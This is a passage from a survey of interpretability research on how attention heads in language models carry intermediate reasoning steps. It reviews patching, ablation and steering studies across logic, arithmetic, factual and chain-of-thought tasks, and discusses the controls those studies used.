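*A Implies B* (2024) studies a problem with several unwritten steps. In an example of such a problem, the rules are that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the question is about C. Worked examples in the prompt lead the model to answer with a short proof that starts from the relevant fact, so its first token should be "A". Before writing it, the model has to find the rule about C, find the facts about A and B, and choose the one that proves C.

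The main intervention changes the question from C to E, so the correct first token becomes "D". The experimenters then copied head outputs, or just their queries, keys or values, from one version into the other. They found four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The two models solved about 83% and 70% of these "or" problems, respectively.

To test whether these heads were enough, they froze every other head at its output for the other question. A score of 1 means that the model prefers the right token as strongly as usual, and −1 means that it prefers the other question's answer just as strongly. With no heads left free the score was −1.0. With the whole circuit free it was 0.94 in Gemma (13 heads) and 0.98 in Mistral (14 heads, one of which belongs to two families). The last two columns show what happened when one family was frozen too:

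| Family | What its heads do | Heads (Gemma / Mistral) | Gemma without it | Mistral without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Attend from the queried letter to its rule | 4 / 5 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Rule-moving | Carry that information to the last position | 3 / 3 | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Fact-processing | Attend to the facts | 4 / 3 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Decision | Attend to the letter to be written | 2 / 4 | −1.11 | −0.89 |

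These figures also give a rough measure of interaction. In Gemma, the four separate drops sum to 6.07, which is 3.1 times the drop of 1.94 from freezing the whole circuit. The ratio in Mistral is 3.6. A strict chain of four stages, each useless without the others, would give a ratio of 4. This is good evidence that the families depend on each other, at least when the rest of the model promotes the wrong answer.

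The 0.94 is weaker evidence about the choice of fact because it comes from comparing "A" with "D". A model that had identified the right rule but could not determine whether A or B was true would still rank "A" above "D". This may be why freezing the fact-processing heads did the least damage.

Other experiments in the paper come closer to testing single steps. Swapping the order of the two rules leaves the answer unchanged, but copying the keys from the swapped prompt should make the rule-locating heads attend to the wrong rule. As expected, those heads' keys had the largest effects. Another experiment changed the facts so that A was false and B was true. In Mistral, copying the keys that the main fact-processing heads use moved the model about 34% of the way to the new answer. Copying the decision heads' keys had little effect, but copying the query of one decision head moved the model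 about 28% of the way. So the decision heads seem to get the information about which fact is true from earlier heads rather than directly from the text.

The Mistral search also found a possible case of backup. Heads 9.25 and 9.26 had only modest effects when patched alone and stood out only when the experimenters patched all four heads that share their keys and values.

Gemma-2-27B has the same four families, plus heads that respond to whether a rule says "and" or "or". Several of its fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads, so its chain is less strict. Small three-layer models trained only on this task mixed the steps together.

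### Symbols and the tokens they stand for

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of hidden result: the role that a token plays in a pattern. The prompt gives two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens, and then the first two tokens of a third. Llama-3.1-70B completed 95% of these correctly. Yang and colleagues propose three stages:

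- Symbol-abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens in each example and mark the third as an A or a B.
- Symbolic-induction heads, in middle layers, use those marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that currently fills that role and copy it to the output.

It is difficult to separate a token's role from the token itself, so the researchers compared prompts such as "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac", where the third token is the same but has role A in the first and role B in the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other makes the model complete the last example by the other rule, the head must carry the role. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example.

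Each intervention had its effect at the expected positions and in the expected order of layers. A probe trained on the outputs of the first two kinds of head could also identify the rule for entirely new tokens with over 98% accuracy. (Nam and colleagues' gating scores agree with these labels, as the previous section described.)

Yang and colleagues then removed heads in order of their patching scores. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control, they removed the lowest-scoring head from the same layer each time, and had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop. This layer-matched control, which the composition-score study lacked, makes it unlikely that the heads matter only because of their depth.

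The same three-stage order appeared in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models tested, but not clearly in GPT-2, which did badly at the task. It also appeared for letter-string and verbal analogies. However, a head's scores on different kinds of verbal analogy correlated weakly or even negatively, so the stages seem to be more general than the heads that carry them out.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on nearly the same task. Three first-layer heads became symbol-abstraction heads, but the other two kinds did not appear. A gradual rotation of the residual stream seemed to perform their function instead. Li and Webb then trained a plain network without attention. Adding the average difference between the two roles to its hidden state made it follow the opposite rule every time, as in the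 transformer. A network can therefore hold this intermediate result without any heads, so finding the result inside a model does not prove that heads produced it.

In another of their experiments, each token always played the same role in training, so models could learn which token goes where and ignore the pattern. These models still scored close to the maximum on similar problems, but changing the role in their activations now almost never changed the answer. They were getting the right answers without the intermediate step, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses it.

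### Why these cases are strong, and how far they reach

In both circuits, the researchers knew beforehand what each step should produce and could change that output without changing much else. They could also predict the exact wrong answer the change should cause. General damage to a model would rarely produce that answer, so seeing it is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy. Quirke's heads failed to show this kind of transfer.

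However, the tests detect only the differences that the prompts are designed to create. The two versions of the logic problem are identical up to the question, so the model processes the rules and facts the same way in both runs until then. A head that processes the facts before the question would have no effect in this test, even if the answer depended on it. *A Implies B* works within this limit and counts only heads that respond to the question as part of its circuit. Word problems in free text often have no altered version that changes one step and leaves everything else in place.

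The role of the MLPs is also unclear. In the logic problem, changing one MLP's output at a time had little effect except in the first layer. But the circuit test left all the MLPs running, so the heads could be carrying results that the MLPs compute.

### Facts that arrive too late

To answer a two-step factual question, a model has to finish the first step early enough to leave layers for the second. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it has to identify Texas while enough layers remain to look up Austin.

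Older work on small models had already suggested that an unstated intermediate term matters. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) added the unnamed entity to an attention layer of GPT-2 models, which raised the probability of the right answer by up to 424%. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used path patching on syllogisms and traced one important late head back to four induction heads.

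*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) measures the layers in which newer models can use an intermediate entity. Each prompt described the entity without naming it, as in "the state containing Dallas". At the last token of the description, the experimenters replaced the hidden state at one layer with the model's own representation of the correct entity. The models could use the entity when it was inserted in layers 2–10 of Qwen2.5-7B, 0–10 of Llama-3-8B and 6–12 of Qwen3-8B. If a model identifies the entity only after these layers, it is too late to use it.

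In a second test, on questions that the models got right, the experimenters stopped all later positions from attending to the middle term. Blocking this attention from the early layers onward removed 40 to 48% of the correct answers. Blocking it only from layer 18 in Llama, 24 in Qwen2.5 or 26 in Qwen3 removed at most 7%. Heads in the layers between must therefore carry needed information from the middle term to later positions. But more than half of the answers stayed correct even with the early block, so the models must have reached them another way, perhaps through a direct association like the Dallas–Austin shortcut.

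Models that take images show a form of the same problem. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that text models recall facts using early layers at the entity's name and later layers at the end of the prompt. When the entity came from a picture, LLaVA-style models used only the later layers. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both, so models that take images don't always fail this way.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer to a later reasoning step can become decodable in an earlier layer than the result it is supposed to depend on. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each head passes its result to the next in a strict sequence. The paper suggests that early layers recall many related facts at once and attention in later layers selects the relevant one.

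When a model runs the same layers several times, a result computed late in one pass can be used in the next. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a model built this way could answer longer chains with each extra loop, and middle terms further along the chain became decodable in much the same staircase pattern. Writing the result down has a similar advantage, because it re-enters at the first layer as a token.

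Most of these experiments change whole layers or positions, so they narrow down when a head has to pass on the middle term but don't identify the head.

### Arithmetic with more than one operation

In arithmetic, the heads may never carry the intermediate result at all. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2) and had it answer immediately. They scored every connection with a fast approximation to path patching, which multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver. The top 1% of connections recovered 85% of the model's performance on average. (Gradients can miss backups, so the other 99% are not all irrelevant.)

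They then copied hidden states into an expression made only of zeros, to see which numbers the model would read out of them. Up to about layer 30, the hidden states at the operand positions encoded the operands. From about layer 31, the intermediate and final results both began to appear at the last position. The important late heads are mostly in layers 23–37 and move the operands to the last position, and the MLPs in layers 31–37 seem to do the calculation.

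In some expressions but not others, the intermediate result faded as the final one emerged, which suggests that the model was converting one into the other. Where this happens, the result passes from MLP to MLP at one position. Heads that bring in the 6 and the 2 still drive the step, because the model needs them to compute the intermediate 4, but no head has to move the 4. Expressions that share an operation also tended to share heads, so the heads that drive one arithmetic step may play no part in another.

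### Models that reason in hidden states

Some newer models are trained to replace written steps with a series of hidden vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies one such training method, CODI. CODI trains the same model to answer both with written steps and with a few hidden vectors in their place, and to match its internal state just before the answer across the two cases.

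Their task has known intermediate results. Starting from $s_1 = x_1$, each step computes

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With two steps, the middle result $s_2$ was decodable at all six hidden vectors. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed $x_2$ and copied in activations from the correct run. Copying at the marker before the first hidden vector could restore accuracy completely. Copying at the first vector restored about 80%, and copying at the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Copying at later vectors restored nothing. Information about the last input, $x_3$, passed separately and directly to the answer position.

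The later vectors could still contribute to the answer. Blocking the answer position from attending to any hidden position cut accuracy to 3.8%, and reopening any one of the first four vectors restored most of the lost accuracy. These vectors therefore look redundant, as in the OR arrangement. This redundancy could also explain why copying a correct value into a later vector had no effect, since the earlier vectors still held the wrong value.

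With three steps, the model formed both middle results, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two middle results could be decoded. Copying activations could still partly repair errors in earlier inputs, especially the more recent ones, so the model was passing on some of that information in another form.

Liang and Pan explain the shortcut by how much information about earlier steps the task discards. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible values, so most of that information no longer matters. Thirty of the fifty possible multipliers discard some information. With a prime modulus, only multiplying by zero does this, so the answer usually depends on every input. On prime-modulus tasks, accuracy fell and intermediate results became hard or impossible to decode.

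The experiments show which hidden positions carry a result, but not which heads put it there. The main model has only three layers with two heads each, so a full interaction analysis would need 64 combinations of heads.

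## Which heads carry the steps of a written chain of thought?

A written step should be easier to trace than an unwritten one because it has its own tokens, but the final answer may not depend on it. The model might use "So Ben has 12 shells" to reach the answer, or the answer might already be determined by the time the model writes that sentence. In the second case, a head could drive the step without affecting the answer.

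### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn, made it answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They kept only solutions in which reasoning clearly helped, so the share of idle steps could be higher on easier questions.

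Confidence mostly rose in one jump. When gpt-oss-20b solved problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, the models kept expressing doubt and rechecking their answers, but their confidence never fell back below halfway between its levels with and without reasoning.

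A second experiment changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a hard school competition. Each altered number moved up or down by at most five. The table shows how often the final answer survived:

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased because the two conditions differ in more than where the errors are. When Scalena and colleagues made changes before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so no later text could correct the errors. When they made changes after the boundary, they left the sound reasoning before it in place. Even so, 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. The model evidently uses the later text even when it could answer without it, so the late steps seem more like backups than text that has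 no effect on the answer.

A head's effect on a reasoning step and its effect on the final answer therefore need separate value functions. For example, a head might copy "12" into a sentence that rechecks earlier work. Removing the head could lower the probability of "12" there without changing the final answer, so an experimenter who scored only final answers would miss its effect on the step. To measure the effect on the answer, the experimenter can use the truncation method to check how much each sentence raises the answer's probability, first with the head on and then with it off.

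The text before the boundary also contains usable intermediate results. In many solutions, gpt-oss-20b first became confident in an answer that it later dropped. These temporary answers tended to recur when the model solved the same problem again, so a researcher could look for the heads that produce one of them.

### The plan and the calculation

Forcing an answer early can miss the sentence that determined the direction of the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* gives an example in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. Then it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. An answer forced right after this proposal would not show the proposal's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

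The study therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, it generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it and could say something else. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and *A* and *A′* are the final answers. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ drops replacements that mean nearly the same thing as $S_i$. Without it, a sentence the model always rewords would be hard to assess.

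Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt were the most important by this measure across 20 solutions to ten problems. When the experimenters instead forced the model to answer early, calculations ranked highest. I think these results are compatible, because a plan determines which calculation the model does and the calculation produces the number.

 

A head could affect the final answer by helping the model choose the decimal route or by helping it multiply by 16, and we can't tell which from final accuracy.

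### Heads that attend to key sentences

If a few sentences steer the rest, some heads must carry information from them to later positions. *Thought Anchors* looks for these heads by their attention patterns. For each head, it averages the attention from every sentence to each earlier sentence at least four back, then scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from later text. Heads differ in how much they concentrate their attention on a few sentences. The paper measures this concentration by the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution, and calls the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

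A head's kurtosis was fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between values measured on one half of the problems and values measured on the other. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was almost as high for randomly chosen heads (0.45).

The link to causal importance is weaker. The attention a sentence got from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. Receiver heads also attended heavily to self-checking sentences, which had little effect on the final answer.

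A third test in the same study blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions of later tokens change. In the binary example, this linked the first expression of doubt about "20" to the text identifying the discrepancy with "19" and to the eventual explanation. Because the test blocks every head at once, it can't show which head carries the connection. Blocking only the receiver heads' attention to that sentence would be a natural next step.

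Repetition in the written text also creates backups. The model works out the decimal value, 419,430, and states it again when it rechecks the conversion. It could use the number from either place when writing a later sentence, so blocking one might change little even if the model needs the number. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that its analyses don't fully handle such independently sufficient causes.

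The study also removed receiver heads, on 32 problems with 16 attempts at each. The model has 1,920 heads, and the controls came from the same layers:

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. At 512 heads, the 9.6-point gap between removing receiver heads and removing control heads is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). Depth cannot explain this gap, although it could explain the accuracy loss when Zhang and colleagues removed composition-oriented heads first. But removing the control heads still lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, nearly three quarters of the loss from removing receiver heads. Most of the loss therefore comes from removing a quarter of the model's heads, regardless of which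 ones.

The paper suggests that so many heads must be removed because long solutions give the model many chances to correct itself. Single-token tasks don't allow this. Removing a head can cause a mistake in one sentence, and the remaining heads can correct it ten sentences later. Scoring each step on a fixed text would prevent this, because the model could not write a correction.

### Comparing reasoning with direct answers

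Another way to find the relevant heads is to compare a run in which the model reasons with one in which it doesn't. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 simple word problems:

1. Run each problem after a worked example with reasoning, and again after an example that gives only the answer. Both examples lead up to the phrase "The answer is".
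2. Take one head's output at one token of the written reasoning, and copy it into the direct run just after that phrase.
3. Measure how close the next-token probabilities come to those of the run with reasoning.
4. Repeat this for every head and token, and average the results by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers.
5. Choose the three best heads for each part of speech, merge the lists, and copy all these heads' outputs at once.

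Copying heads one at a time had no meaningful effect. Copying the merged set, usually about a dozen heads, reduced the average distance between the two sets of probabilities from 0.387 to 0.242, on a scale from 0 to 0.693. Copying in random vectors instead gave a distance of 0.402.

The experimenters then zeroed the heads. These are the accuracies in three settings:

| Heads zeroed | With reasoning | Direct answers | Bare equations |
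|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.63% | 31.25% | 34.38% |
| Chosen by copying from the reasoning run | 0% | 12.50% | 9.38% |
| Chosen by copying in random vectors | 12.50% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Chosen at random | 37.50% | 15.63% | 34.38% |

Removing the selected heads cut accuracy from 65.63% (21 of 32 problems) to 0%. Removing random heads left 12 correct answers, so the selected heads clearly matter more than average. The third row is a harder comparison. Its heads had merely responded well to random vectors, yet zeroing them left only four correct answers. With so few problems, chance could easily produce a difference between none and four. Many of the selected heads may therefore be ones that disrupt the output in general when disturbed.

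These heads also matter when the model writes no reasoning. On bare equations, zeroing them reduced the number of correct answers from 11 to 3, while zeroing random heads made no difference. When the model did write out its reasoning, some failures had little to do with the steps, such as leaving out the phrase "The answer is" or mixing material from the worked example into the solution. The paper therefore describes the heads as supporting reasoning and does not claim that they form a circuit for reasoning alone.

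This is partly because the selection procedure measures how much a head can affect the first token of the answer, which favours heads that help output the answer over heads that help write a reasoning step. Tokens late in the reasoning may already contain the answer, so a head could produce it just by copying from them.

*Thinking Sparks!* compares models before and after training to reason. It finds a circuit in each and calls a head emergent if it appears only in the second. The score for a connection from component *u* to component *v* is

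$$s_{uv} = (z_u - z_u') \cdot \bar{g}_v$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are *u*'s outputs on two prompts. The gradient $\bar{g}_v$ measures how strongly *v*'s input affects the model's output, averaged over several points between the two runs. Because of this averaging, a score of this kind can register redundant heads, though it doesn't show which head backs up which. In the earlier example of a reader *r* with two interchangeable suppliers, the gradient for either supplier is zero when every head is on. Moving all the gates together from 0 to 1 and averaging the gradients gives 2/3 for *r*, 1/6 for each supplier and 0 for the idle head, which are their Shapley values.

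The two prompts differ in how the answer opens. One opens like a reasoning model ("Okay, so I have this problem") and the other like the base model ("To determine"). The resulting circuits may therefore reflect the choice of style more than any step that follows.

Training on worked solutions added many heads, and most of them stayed in the circuit. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewards answers relative to others in the same batch of attempts, added few heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and those heads entered and left the circuit as the reward changed. Some of that turnover could be noise, since heads with nearly equal scores can swap places at the cut-off.

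Zeroing five to ten heads gave mixed results in two distilled models, which had learned from the solutions of a larger model:

| Heads zeroed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AIME 2025 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| Emergent | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| In the base model's circuit only | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |
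| From a trivia circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Without its emergent heads, the smaller model answered one fewer question correctly on AIME 2024 and three fewer on AIME 2025. The larger model answered four more correctly on AIME 2024 and one more on AIME 2025. On AMC, another competition, the smaller model's score fell more after removing heads found only in the base model's circuit than after removing emergent heads. These results don't show that the emergent heads drive reasoning specifically.

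The study also found no heads that work only when a model writes out its reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, which lets users turn written reasoning on and off, turning it off added many heads to the circuit. Zeroing some of these heads raised the score without reasoning from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 67.4% to 61.4% on AMC.

### Heads for different kinds of step

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying single reasoning steps. They had GPT-4o break questions into sub-questions and label each sub-question with one of eight functions, such as retrieval from the text, recall of knowledge, calculation or logical reasoning. After human checks, 570 questions with 3,402 sub-questions remained. They trained a probe to identify each sub-question's function from the outputs of all the heads while a model answered, and ranked the heads by how much each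 contributed to the probe's decision.

They then suppressed the top heads for each function. The table shows the percentage of sub-answers that stayed similar to the original, for retrieval and recall in two models:

| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B: retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Qwen3-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
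| Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen, intervening on each set of heads mainly damaged that set's own function, as expected if separate groups of heads drive the functions. In Llama, intervening on the retrieval heads disrupted recall at least as much as intervening on the recall heads did, although a second similarity score favoured the recall heads. Another exception was Llama-3.2-3B, where suppressing calculation heads left more calculation answers intact than suppressing random heads did.

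The measure is poorly suited to calculation. Ma and colleagues count an answer as unaffected if its wording or meaning is close enough to the original. If "Ben has 12 shells" became "Ben has 15 shells", the answer could easily count as unaffected even though the step is now wrong, and a correct answer in different words could count as affected. When they instead graded 100 GSM8K problems by the final number, suppressing the calculation heads cut accuracy from 82% to 38% in Llama and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3-8B. So calculation probably depends on these heads more than the similarity scores suggest.

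Another experiment tested whether errors in early steps make later steps fail. With retrieval heads suppressed, scores on later steps of calculation, inference, logic and decision-making all fell to zero, while suppressing the heads for grammar had little effect. But the retrieval heads stayed off during the later steps too, and those steps might have needed them directly, for instance to look up a number in an earlier answer. Restoring the heads before each later step would show whether earlier errors alone are enough to cause the failures. Some of the samples also look very small, since scores of 66.67% and 57.14% match two out of three and four out of seven.

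### Readable heads and useful heads

A probe can pick out a head that the model doesn't rely on. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) show how much the heads a probe picks out can differ from those the model uses. They asked models for direct answers, recorded every head just before the answer began, and compared the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. Most heads differed between the two groups, so correctness could be read from most of them.

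They then tried steering, which adds a vector to a head's output as the model runs. An older method, Inference-Time Intervention, steers the heads whose outputs let a probe predict the property most accurately. This method cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%, and it reduced accuracy in eight of nine cases across three models and three benchmarks.

Dutta and colleagues instead chose heads by their predicted effect on the answer's first token:

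$$s_h = \big\langle\, W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-),\; W_O\, \sigma_h \theta_h \,\big\rangle$$

Here $\theta_h$ points from the head's average activation on wrong answers to its average on right ones, and $\sigma_h$ is the usual spread of its activations along that direction. The vectors $p_+$ and $p_-$ give how often each token comes first in right and wrong answers, respectively, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. A high score means that pushing the head's activation along $\theta_h$ should favour the tokens that usually start right answers.

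Steering eight such heads raised GSM8K accuracy by 16 points on average, according to the paper's abstract, but its results table shows gains of 16.9 points for Llama, 13.6 for Qwen3-4B and 38.6 for Gemma, which average 23. On MATH-500, steering the selected heads raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering random heads from the same layers raised it only to 41.1%. Steering the selected heads in a random direction lowered accuracy to 39.7%.

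The heads start a derivation. Correct answers tended to open with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Steered models wrote more, with Llama's average GSM8K answer growing from 93 to 143 tokens. Opening every answer with "To", without steering, would show how much of the gain comes from that word. Ma and colleagues also steered heads from "incorrect" towards "correct", but steering calculation heads gained them at most two points on GSM8K. Their Llama model scored 82% before steering, compared with 66.8% under the direct-answer prompt, so it was probably already writing out its steps.

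Steering also tests something different from ablation. In a development test, the best steering strengths were about 16 standard deviations for Llama and 26 for Qwen, far outside the range the heads reach on their own. The results show that steering these heads can start a chain of thought, but not whether the heads do so in normal use. They also don't link any of the heads to a later step.

### Testing the candidates together

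None of these studies calculated an interaction between heads. The sequential patching study came closest, because it copied heads both one at a time and together. It interprets the difference between the two results as a sign of coordination, but a dozen effects too small to notice could also add up to a visible one. The existing measurements are enough to check this by adding up the single-head changes in the margin between the right answer and its closest competing answer, then comparing the sum with the joint change.

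The figures published in *Cognitive Mirrors* imply some dependence between groups. In Llama, suppressing retrieval heads disrupted 66.7% of recall answers, and suppressing recall heads disrupted 61.6%. These effects can't be additive, because they sum to 128% and suppressing both groups can't disrupt more than 100% of answers. Either the two groups share heads, or some answers need both groups. Removing the shared heads, then each group's remaining heads, then both sets of remaining heads together would distinguish between these explanations.

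In COMPASS, steering one head raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and steering two, four and eight heads raised it to 80.4%, 81.9% and 83.7%. The gains might shrink because the heads can replace one another, but they could also shrink because the best head was steered first and because accuracy was approaching the 83.4% reached with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Steering each head alone and measuring the logit of "To" instead of accuracy would remove both complications.

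Interaction tests could matter most for interpreting the negative results. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that distillation mostly adds heads to the base model's circuit instead of replacing it. Removing only the emergent heads from the 7-billion-parameter model did little harm, but the model may still normally use them, with the older heads able to do the work when they are removed. Removing both groups together would test this.

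The receiver heads and the heads from *Cognitive Mirrors* could also serve as the primary set for Conditional Co-Ablation, which would then look for their backups. The test should hold the solution fixed up to one step before the commitment boundary and score only that step's result, so that any compensation has to come from other heads in the same forward pass.

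## How can damage to one reasoning step be told from general damage?

A model can fail a mathematics problem even when its reasoning is sound, because it misreads a number, loses coherence mid-sentence, or never states the right answer it found. If final accuracy is the only measure, heads that support fluency or instruction following can look like reasoning heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, for example, some failures were outputs that left out the closing phrase.

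An easy first check is whether the output still contains a readable answer. Mishra made this check while pruning heads from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Only 56–64% of outputs kept a usable format when heads were chosen for removal by their effect on the final-answer tokens, compared with more than 97% when the same number were chosen by their effect on the reasoning text. Accuracy still fell by about half in the second case, so missing answers can't explain most of that loss, but misread questions could.

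### Random heads from the same layers

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used matched random heads in a counting task. A passage of about 10,000 tokens contains up to ten records, such as a city's score in an audit, and the model has to count them. It lists the records before giving the total, so each listed record is a written step with a known right answer.

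They ranked heads by how much attention each paid to the next record just before the model listed it. Then they zeroed the top 128 of 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, and the top 6 of the 56 heads in Gemma-4-E4B that can attend to the whole passage. The ablation started just before the last record and continued to the end of the output. Each control removed the same number of random heads from each layer and left the selected heads on. The table shows how much the failure rate rose, in percentage points:

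| Model | Next record, selected heads | Next record, random heads | Final count, selected heads | Final count, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 10 | 100 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 80 | 6.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than neighbouring heads for finding the next record. The contrast is much weaker for the final count, because removing random heads also ruins a third to a half of the answers.

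If we check only the final count, we can also misidentify the damaged step. With only the top 64 heads turned off, Qwen still listed the next record correctly in at least nine of ten passages, but it never gave the right total. With 64 random layer-matched heads turned off, it gave the right total 86.7% of the time. The top 64 heads therefore matter far more to the final answer than the random ones, but most of the damage comes after the model has found the last record.

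Backup heads may explain why finding the next record still worked after 64 heads were removed but not after 128. When Shan and colleagues removed small sets of Qwen's heads, some later heads attended more to the next record, but they did not test whether this extra attention preserved accuracy. They also did not match the heads by the size of their outputs, and removing a head that writes a large vector may do more damage whatever the vector contains. The percentages are also coarse, because each model was tested on only ten passages.

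Matching control heads by layer gets harder as the selected set grows. When Shan and colleagues repeated the experiment with bulleted lists, they needed 17 control heads from one layer but only 15 were left, so they drew that control set from the whole model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) had to take 103 of 130 control heads from nearby layers, typically three layers away.

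A control can also fail because the model is fragile. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of removing heads assigned a role in logic problems with the effect of removing heads assigned none, taking out 8 to 64 at a time. In Qwen3 models, removing the role heads did much more damage. In Mistral, removing either kind sharply lowered accuracy, so little can be concluded about its role heads. Removing fewer heads might have been more informative.

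### Two kinds of selected head

Random heads can be a weak comparison, because most of them may do little on any task. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, also compared two sets of heads selected for opposite properties. One of their questions places a painting north of Ali, has Ali turn around, and asks where the painting is now. The right answer changes if "north" becomes "south", but not if the painting becomes a vase.

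For each question, they made three changes of each kind and estimated the effect of copying each head's output from the changed prompt into the original run. They ranked heads by the difference between the two effects. Heads at one end are content-sensitive (they respond to the painting or the vase), and heads at the other end are abstraction-sensitive (they respond to the relation). They zeroed increasing numbers of each kind, and compared the results with five random sets of the same size that shared no heads with either. (Three separate sets are possible only up to a third of the model's heads, although the ablations went up to half.)

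Studdiford and Lupyan measured the correlation between the model's answers and people's accuracy on the same questions. In Gemma-4-12B, removing content-sensitive heads lowered this correlation by about 0.2 more than removing either abstraction-sensitive heads or random heads did. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads did no more damage than removing random ones, and Studdiford and Lupyan report that it did less.

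Depth might explain this difference, because the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers and the random sets were not matched by layer. The number of heads removed can't explain it. A head with two large, similar effects also ranks near the middle, where it can end up in a random set. Including such general-purpose heads could make random removal look more harmful.

Accuracy is a useful second measurement. Across 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. In Gemma-4-12B alone, the published coefficient has the opposite sign, so removing content-sensitive heads seems to have harmed accuracy less than removing random heads did, while harming the match with people more. If so, general damage can't explain the Gemma result.

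### Tasks that do not need the step

Matched heads show whether the selected heads matter more than others. To find out what they matter for, an experimenter also has to remove them during a task that doesn't need the step. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) compared factual recall with linguistic puzzles, disabling layers, heads and neurons associated with each:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
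|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

The two-way pattern is important because a drop in the reasoning score alone could mean that puzzles are easier to disrupt. But recall questions and puzzles differ in many ways besides the number of steps, so the result doesn't isolate an intermediate step.

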